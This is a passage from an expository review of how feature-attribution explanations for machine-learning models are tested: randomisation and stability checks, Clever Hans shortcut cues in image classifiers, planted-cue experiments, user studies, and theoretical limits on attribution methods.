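In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to test explanations when the correct explanation is unknown. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and compared the explanations from before and after. They randomized all the weights at once, one layer at a time, and progressively more layers. The random network has learned nothing, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot be showing what the original learned. In a simple model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so it has to change when they do. In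 a second test, they compared explanations from a normally trained network with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that these methods had performed well on other measures. In ROAR, a removal test, the best scores on photographs of birds came from versions of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad that started from Guided Backpropagation. A good result on a removal test therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will pass a randomisation test.

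*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing a model's weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. But the paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. This noise may cause part of the change, and a large difference between two maps does not prove that the original was accurate.

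Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those for a random network. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed this version of the test, and the paper found no reason to prefer ordinary gradients to it.

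The original failure still matters for ordinary photographs, where a Guided Backpropagation map may look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. But the later experiment shows that the method's maps can depend on the network's weights.

Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate several objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights changed, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot support that conclusion, because a method that scattered dots at random over the image, using the weights only as the random seed, would also produce a different map for every network. Passing the test shows only that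 an explanation is sensitive to the weights.

### Changing the input slightly

A stability test makes a small change to the input and compares the explanations before and after. If the network changes its answer, a faithful explanation should usually change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore counts only the cases where the predicted class stays the same.

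They rotated each photograph by 15 degrees, moved it 20 pixels sideways, brightened it, added noise or compressed it as a JPEG. They compared the maps in three ways and averaged the results. The first is how similar the maps look, the second is how well the rankings of all the pixel values agree, and the third is how far the sets of the top 100 values overlap. Across about 70,000 images, four networks and four explanation methods, they computed some 6.4 million explanations. These are the averages for ImageNet:

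| Method | Similar appearance | Agreement of rankings | Overlap of top 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

GradientSHAP uses gradients to estimate Shapley values. An overlap of 0.06 means that the two maps shared only about 11 of their top 100 values. On the scale for rankings, 0.5 means no relationship, so 0.58 is a weak relationship. Grad-CAM ranked first for every combination of network and dataset, and changing the method generally made more difference than changing the network.

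Restricting the test to unchanged predictions matters because it would otherwise mostly compare explanations of different answers. Averaged over networks and datasets, the reported share of images that kept their predicted class was 34.5% after adding noise, 30.9% after rotation, and only 0.1% after the sideways move. The exact shares are uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The highest rates reported for the five changes average 41%, yet the average reported for ImageNet is 63%.

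Grad-CAM's lead also comes partly from its low resolution. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse maps, which can be only seven squares by seven before enlargement, absorb small changes. Their formulas also compare the two maps position by position, without turning the second map back after a rotation. An explanation therefore scores lower when the photograph is rotated and the heat map correctly follows the dog's head to its new place. A coarse map's score drops less because the head may still fall within the same square. The lack of realignment weakens their finding that rotation destabilises explanations more than noise does. They also stress that a stable method may consistently highlight irrelevant features.

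Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that explanations may be unstable because the model is, not because the explanation method is flawed. Two photographs can look almost identical to a person while a network responds to them very differently. In one example, a network misclassified about half the copies of an image with faint noise added, and 85% with slightly more noise. A correct explanation would change along with the network's behavior. Keeping only the cases with the same predicted class doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network's confidence in "dog" might still drop from 95% to 55%.

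Their alternative counts two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the network gives them similar raw scores for the predicted class. For each image, they trained a separate network to generate similar inputs, then measured how much the explanations differed. They ran the test on well-trained models and on deliberately undertrained ones. For one image collection, an older stability measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained model and fourth on the undertrained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both.

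Kiourti and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that they have separated the method from the model. The agreement suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a method could actually be more stable on one model than on another. They also allowed the raw score to differ by up to 5, a generous margin that can change the odds the network gives its answer by a factor of about 148 if the other scores stay fixed.

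A model can give two inputs the same output for different reasons, so their explanations need not match. The OR loan model, for example, gives the same score to an applicant with only a good income and to one with only low debt, but a faithful explanation should name a different feature for each. Restricting the test to nearby inputs makes such cases less likely but does not rule them out.

Stability can also conflict with other signs of faithfulness. In experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less stable but had higher fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing groups of features and checking whether the attributions matched the resulting fall in the output, so the out-of-distribution objection applies here too. Still, the result does not support using stability as a substitute for faithfulness.

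### Passing all three tests

If a method passes removal, randomisation and stability tests, its top-ranked features tend to affect the output more than random ones do, under the replacements tested. Its explanations also depend on the trained weights and do not shift much under the small changes tested. This is good evidence that the method responds to something real in the network. But the results are usually averages over many inputs, so they cannot guarantee a correct explanation of why one applicant was refused. They also do not show that the sizes of the scores are right, because many of the tests use only the ranking.

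An explanation can also pass all three tests while leaving out something important. For example, a network might recognise horses partly by the animal and partly by a photographer's watermark in the corner, while the explanation method highlights only the horse. Removing the horse would still lower the network's score more than removing random patches of the same size. Randomising the network's weights would change the map, and adding faint noise to the image would not, so the method would pass without revealing the watermark. Researchers can test whether a method reveals such a cue by planting one themselves, so that they know what a correct explanation must include.

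## Whether explanations expose a model that relies on the wrong cue

The watermark in the horse photographs has a real precedent. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively.

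Lapuschkin and colleagues explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, from the last layer back to the pixels. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

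The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Even someone who distrusts heat maps should accept this evidence, because it depends only on the models' outputs.

Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but had learned to read the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests that in extreme cases an explanation for a single test image can expose such a predictor. The tag was an easy case, though, because it was small, stayed in roughly the same place and was obvious to anyone who looked there.

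The neural network had its own fault, which was harder to find. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each photograph square, which was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories. They noticed it only after a program grouped the heat maps by similarity and the aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct groups. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

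### Hospital markings

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), heat maps also revealed that networks relied on left and right markers in chest X-rays, but the researchers already had grounds for suspicion. They knew that the 408 positive images came from published figures and websites, while the negative ones came from a single American hospital, and that the networks did much worse on X-rays from Spain. The heat maps helped them work out which differences between the sources mattered.

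The maps often highlighted the shoulders as well as the markers. When the researchers moved the collarbones to the top edge of an image, the network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose, so the network was probably using the patient's position too. They then trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It often added or removed markers, but it also changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect. The data therefore contained real signs of the disease as well as spurious ones.

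A heat map in an earlier study of pneumonia is easier to misread. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored each network by how often it ranked an image with pneumonia above one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the new Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861.

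To test whether networks were relying on the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rate in the training data from each of two sources, Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the rate was 5% in both, a network scored 0.739 on data from those sources and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. This test, which used no heat maps, is strong evidence that the networks were exploiting the hospital.

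The study's heat maps come from a separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital. They highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This shows how a network could recognise where an X-ray came from, but not what the pneumonia networks did. The token was not necessary, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia network could therefore identify the hospital from the lung area itself, and a heat map that highlighted the lungs would look reassuring even if the network was relying on signs of the hospital rather than of pneumonia.

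### Wolves, huskies and newsgroup posts

The best-known demonstration of LIME used a deliberately flawed classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

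Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
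| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, as 12 had on the first. Snow is also easy to see and name, and the two mistakes showed that the model relied on it.

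Another experiment in the same paper, closer to ordinary use, tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It correctly classified 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites, because it relied on authors' names and other details specific to the newsgroups. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these words, correctly classified 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both versions side by side and were good at picking the one that worked better on the websites, even though its test accuracy was lower.

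The researchers had not told these workers which words were the problem, so this counts as discovery. Their task was easier than the one most testers face, because they had a better model to compare with and each feature was a readable word.

### Planted cues

Researchers can control what a network learns by planting a cue in its training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only the backgrounds, the network distinguished sky from bamboo 97% of the time, so it had learned the cue.

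All 15 attribution methods tested gave weight to the background. Their scores depended on which reference map the researchers treated as correct. One map assigned all attribution to the background, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08 against it, where 1 is a perfect match. Another map weighted the background by the attribution it received when the animal was absent, and the same two methods scored 0.89 and 0.98 against it.

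In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) went on to ask whether explanations would reveal a cue that nobody was looking for. They trained networks to judge bone development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or identify dog breeds. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to one class in the training data.

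A network may not use a cue that is in its training data, so Adebayo and colleagues checked separately whether each network did. They called a network reliant if adding the cue made it assign more than 85% of images from other classes to the class with the cue, and normal if each cue moved less than 10%. The table gives the average similarity of heat maps for the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

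| Heat maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur-reliant network on blurred images, against a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

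The maps highlight a tag that the network relies on (first row), but they also highlight it, somewhat less, when the network ignores it (second row). On the dog photographs, gradient maps even matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). Someone who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it and run the network again before concluding that the network relies on it.

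The third row represents a tester who has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this tester would not discover the fault from the maps. Yet three of the four scores are low, which means the maps differed between the networks. The scores do not show whether a person could recognise the difference as a sign of a fault, or how much the maps of two normal networks would differ.

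This is also a harsh test of finding an unknown cue. A tester who looked through the horse photographs would soon have found a tag, because a fifth of them had one. The blur is a more serious problem because the maps failed to show it even on blurred images.

Zhou and colleagues had reached a similar result by altering datasets so that networks had to depend on particular features. If labels are random and only one class carries a mark, any accuracy above chance on new images must come from the mark. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou's group also found attribution ineffective for cues that are hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues add that Bastings and colleagues ran similar tests on text classifiers and found that a method's success depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

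### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and did not warn the rest.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user defines with example images, or the training images with the most influence on the output. A control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

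| Explanation | No warning: normal | No warning: reliant | Warning: normal | Warning: reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model that relied on the wrong cue. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating to 3, compared with 4 in the control group. The explanations may have made people doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who gave that rating might still deploy the model. One-point differences also need caution, because participants who had a warning but no explanation rated this model above the normal one.

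Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier to use a network's explanations to predict whether it relied on the cue. They trained the classifier on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

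On one set of pictures, the classifier was at least 98% accurate when given Integrated Gradients maps, even for pictures that had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. A person would see nothing wrong with those maps. On the other set, its accuracy for such pictures was only 59% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This shows that the maps can contain evidence of the fault. But a tester couldn't use the same method to find an unknown fault, because the classifier learned from 70 networks with the very fault it was detecting, and a tester would already need to know what to look for to build such networks.

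The evidence that explanations can confirm a suspected cue is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can reveal an unsuspected one. But once somebody suspects a cue, they can often test it without an explanation by adding or removing it and watching the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. Explanations would be most valuable before anyone suspects a cue, but that is where they have done worst in controlled tests. They can still help to confirm a cue that is hard to edit, such as the type of scanner, since TCAV needs only example images.

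Explanations have sometimes revealed that a model relies on the wrong cue, as with the source tag and the newsgroup words. In both cases, the explanations covered inputs that contained the cue, and a person could recognise it. The aeroplane padding example suggests that using a program to compare many explanations can find cues that people miss when they look at one map at a time.

### Models with a known formula

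Planting a cue tests whether an explanation includes one important feature. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) also tests whether explanations give each feature the right amount of credit, using thousands of models generated from formulas. One model, x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, uses only two of its four features. When features share a term, the formula does not determine how to divide the credit between them, so the researchers compared the total credit for the linked features.

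In a test of LIME, KernelSHAP and three other explanation methods, KernelSHAP did best, but all five did worse as the models gained features and interactions. Some explanations closely matched the model's output but were wrong about how much individual features contributed to it.

In the original LIME paper, by contrast, the method found over 90% of the important words in models that used at most ten words per text. The two results are compatible, because identifying which features a small model uses is easier than measuring how much each feature contributes in a complicated one.

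KernelSHAP also beat SHAPR, a conditional version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. When features are correlated, this kind of test can favour methods that ignore the correlations, because any credit given to a feature the formula doesn't use counts as an error.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects to several standards that researchers treat as ground truth. Some image benchmarks score an explanation higher for highlighting the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. An explanation that showed the model relying on the source tag would lose marks on such a benchmark. Other tests take the coefficients of a linear model as the right answer for every input, although a local explanation should depend on the input.

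Rawal and colleagues instead propose testing how well the top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real data. This avoids running the model on unnatural inputs, but it is a poor way to find spurious cues. If only one class of X-rays has a tag, the tag will predict the outputs of any accurate network, including one that doesn't use it.

### Trust in a faulty model

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents wanted explanations for debugging a model. An explanation that misses the fault could make matters worse by reassuring them. One method in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which identifies the training images that most influenced an output, seems capable of this. When a network relied on the wrong cue, more of those images came from the same class as the image being classified, which a user would normally take as a sign of a sound model.

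However, the people in these experiments did not become more trusting. Those who saw explanations without a warning gave the model that relied on the wrong cue a median rating of 3, one point below the control group's, and the number of students who trusted the husky classifier fell from 10 to 3. Participants in both experiments judged the model as a whole, so the results do not show whether an explanation makes people more likely to accept a particular wrong answer.

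People may also pay more attention to the answers than to the explanations. In the 2020 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rated the classifiers on the same five-point scale. With both gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal model. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

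The testers were firmer about a model trained on wrong labels, which they rated 1, 2 and 1, but they said they had judged it mainly by its predictions. Its heat maps looked much like those of a model trained on correct labels. A model that relies on a spurious cue usually gives right answers on familiar data, so testers who judge by the answers are likely to miss that reliance.

People can struggle to spot a model's mistakes even when the explanation is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people saw the coefficients of a linear model that predicted house prices. The model used these coefficients to compute its predictions, but people still found it hard to spot its mistakes.

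## What attribution scores cannot establish

Experiments with planted cues show that particular methods missed particular faults, but a better interpretation of the same scores might have caught them. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved that for some simple questions about a model, no way of interpreting the scores from a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Much of the theorem's practical importance depends on whether its premises hold.

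### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's output for her. She needs a rule for turning the attribution scores into an answer, such as "yes if income's attribution score is positive". The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it gives "yes" when the output would rise, and its specificity is the chance that it gives "no" when the output would not. Bilodeau and colleagues use the worst case of each, which is the rule's chance of being right for the possible model it handles worst.

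According to the theorem, no rule that uses only the scores can have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. Guessing without the scores already gives a sum of 1. For example, someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

Attribution scores that satisfy completeness can fail to show how a small change in a feature would affect a model's output. Suppose a model has a single feature, x, and the baseline averages over all values of x from −1 to 1. Completeness then requires the score for x to equal the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. At x = 0, the models f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all output 0, and their average outputs are also 0, so x gets a score of 0 in each. But a small increase in x raises the output of the first model, lowers that of the second and leaves that of the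 third unchanged.

This example works because x equals the baseline average. At x = 0.5, the same models would get scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the sign of each score would give the right answer. To create the same confusion at other inputs, the proof uses models whose slope varies.

Suppose the user cares only about changes of up to 0.1 around x = 0. In that range, which covers a tenth of the baseline, one model follows f(x) = x and another follows f(x) = −x, so both average 0. If both models average −1/3 outside the range, their overall average is 0.9 × (−1/3) = −0.3. Both then get an attribution of 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3, even though one rises in the range and the other falls. If they averaged +1/3 outside it, both would get −0.3. If the user answers "yes, the model rises" with probability p when she sees a given score, she is right about the first model with probability p and about the second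 with probability 1 − p, which is no better than guessing.

The argument uses completeness to tie the score to the average over the baseline, and linearity to extend the result to models that add up separate functions of several features. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include the altered ones, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. The baseline has to reach beyond the range the user cares about, because the alterations lie outside that range. Finally, the user must see only the scores, because running the two models at x = 0.1 would immediately tell them apart.

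SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what their users can infer. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

### What escapes it

Linear models are an exception because their slope is the same everywhere, so behaviour far from the input is good evidence about behaviour near it. A feature's score is its slope times its distance from the baseline average, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the slope from the score, unless the distance is zero.

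The gradient can also handle very small changes. Its sign shows whether a small enough increase in an input would raise the output, and the theorem does not cover it because it is not complete. Other researchers have deliberately given up completeness. *Prospector Heads* (2024), for example, cites the theorem as a main motivation for a method whose scores need not add up to the prediction. Falling outside the theorem's scope does not prove that a method works.

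A gradient describes how a model's output responds to small changes in the input, but it doesn't show how small those changes must be for the description to hold. Günther, Szabados and colleagues address this kind of problem for gradients, counterfactual explanations and SHAP in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They start with all the models a user considers possible that would give an applicant the output she received, then keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if, for a random group of other applicants, there is some chance that the remaining models cannot produce every pattern of outputs that the original set could.

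If a decision tree can have unlimited depth, one applicant's SHAP scores rule out nothing about how it treats other applicants. For almost any finite list of others, and any outputs a tree might give them, some tree produces exactly those outputs while giving the first applicant the same output and SHAP scores as before. This is possible because a deep enough tree can put each person on the list in a tiny branch of their own. Explanations for a thousand applicants would not help either. But a tree with at most K levels of questions has at most 2^K endpoints, so it can't give everyone on a long enough list a separate branch, and SHAP becomes informative.

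Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative if the slope cannot change arbitrarily fast. Suppose a bank's score rises by 2 points per £1,000 at an applicant's present income. Her score could still fall after a £10 pay rise. But if the bank also guarantees that the slope changes by at most 0.5 for each further £1,000, her score after any pay rise of less than £8,000 must be higher than it is now. Few explanations come with a guarantee about how fast the slope can change.

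If a counterfactual is the nearest altered input that changes the decision, every closer input gets the original decision, so the counterfactual provides information about a whole region of inputs. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a close example without proving it is the closest. Without that proof, an applicant learns only the model's answer for one altered file.

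Günther and colleagues define informativeness by what a user can rule out with certainty, which is a stricter standard than most people need. A loan officer might reasonably assume that a trained model does not contain a special branch for every applicant. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for future work, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. They are concerned with legal and safety-critical uses, where somebody relies on the explanation being right.

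Bilodeau and colleagues' proof uses highly non-linear models, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the failure of simple scores to capture them as unsurprising. It proves that standard attributions also fail on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Whether the worst case matters

A worst-case theorem may matter little in practice. A rule could be right about 99% of the networks people train and still have a sensitivity of zero because of one network that nobody would build. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about ordinary practice because they used trained networks instead of specially constructed ones. In those experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing. Simpler methods that focus on the model's behaviour near the input could do better on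 tabular data, such as loan files, but not on images.

The results concern particular questions about how outputs respond to changes, so the scores may still be useful for other purposes. But they give good reason to think the theorem matters beyond strange functions. The poor results on images also suggest that choosing an incomplete method does not by itself solve the problem.

### Asking the model directly

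Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, to find out whether a slightly higher income would help, one can raise the income in the file by various small amounts and check the model's scores.

A bank could easily query a small model of its own repeatedly to examine a decision, but an applicant with only the bank's letter could not. Repeated runs of a large model for each decision might also be expensive. Many attribution methods query the model too, but LIME, for instance, then compresses the results into one weighted sum, which may lose the answer the applicant needed.

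Direct querying also requires someone to think of the question first, so it cannot replace heat maps for finding unsuspected cues, such as the source tag in the horse photographs. Researchers must still choose realistic changes, which is difficult.

### Useful advice cannot always be stable

Many people want an explanation so that they can get a better result next time, a goal researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that recourse conflicts with stability.

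The definition of useful advice is lenient. The attributions give a direction in which to change the features, and the advice succeeds if the person can get a good enough result by moving some distance in that direction, within the limits of what they can change. Any direction that works is acceptable, and if none works, the attributions can be anything. Stability requires only that the attributions change continuously, without jumps, as the input changes. The theorem is that for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet both requirements.

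The model f(x) = x² shows why an attribution that changes continuously with the input cannot always tell a person which way to change it. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change x by at most 1. From x = −0.6 they must move left, because moving right takes them no further than 0.4, where the output is lower. From x = 0.6 they must move right. Between −0.25 and 0.25, either direction works. To indicate the right direction, the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and at that point it gives the person no direction, although moving either way would work.

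SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model, so it is stable, but it fails to provide recourse at x = 0, where the attribution is zero. Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it is possible, but they have to change abruptly near x = 0, because the nearest solution is on the left at x = −0.01 and on the right at x = 0.01.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a more familiar example, based on van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. An imagined website checks the contrast of profile pictures by squaring the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. If the two are equally bright, lightening or darkening the background would help. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps, so following them would have changed nothing.

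The theorem covers counterfactuals, which are meant to suggest changes, as well as attributions, which arguably are not. SHAP's documentation warns against using its values to decide what to change, and a score of zero at x = 0 may correctly measure something else. The problem the theorem describes can arise whenever people with similar inputs need opposite advice, and adding one squared term to a linear model can cause it.

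When the two aims conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. They prove that both are possible in some settings, such as when the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every rejected applicant then has a single nearest accepted input, which shifts smoothly as the applicant's file changes. For other models, the researchers suggest giving people several options. The owner of the picture could learn that either a lighter or a darker background would work, and these options need not change abruptly when the picture changes slightly.

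When two similar applicants receive very different explanations, the method may be at fault, or the difference may be the only way to give both of them good advice. This makes stability harder to use as a test of explanations.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting scores for the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order or their signs. One interviewee had seen a loan refusal where one explanation counted a bankruptcy in favour of refusal and another counted it against refusal.

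Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They used the methods to explain a neural network's predictions on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods agreed better on which features belonged in the top five, but with only seven features, any two top-five lists must share at least three.

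On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. This measure is strict, since a word ranked third by one method and fourth by the other counts as a disagreement. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

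In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reply that such methods may disagree because they describe different things. They show that eight popular methods, including all six in the earlier comparison, fit a simple weighted sum to the model but over different neighbourhoods, meaning different collections of altered inputs. They also use different measures of error. For example:

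| Method | Changes over which it approximates the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny changes to the features |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the features |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled down towards zero |
| LIME | Features switched off, with copies close to the original counting most |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with copies weighted by Shapley's formula |

Attribution methods can rank the same inputs differently and still all be right. Suppose a linear model computes a score as 2 × years of credit history + 5 × number of guarantors, and an applicant has ten years and one guarantor. The gradient is 2 for credit history and 5 for guarantors, so it ranks guarantors first. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both give 20 for credit history and 5 for guarantors, so they rank credit history first. Another guarantor would add more to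 the score than another year of credit history, but credit history contributed 20 of the applicant's 25 points.

Han and colleagues prove that if a weighted sum cannot match a model exactly, no explanation of that model is accurate everywhere. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any weighted sum could achieve over all inputs. This also helps explain Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients summarise the model's behaviour all the way out to the baseline, while a question about a small pay rise concerns a much smaller neighbourhood.

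The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues applied several explanation methods to a network that predicts life expectancy from country data, then changed the features that each method ranked lowest, expecting little effect on the output. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when they set those features to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

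Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that can exactly recover the model when the model is simple. For continuous features such as income, this favours gradients and SmoothGrad, which return a linear model's weights, here 2 and 5. But choosing by this criterion assumes that the user wants the weights. Someone who wants to know where the applicant's 25 points came from needs the features' contributions, 20 and 5.

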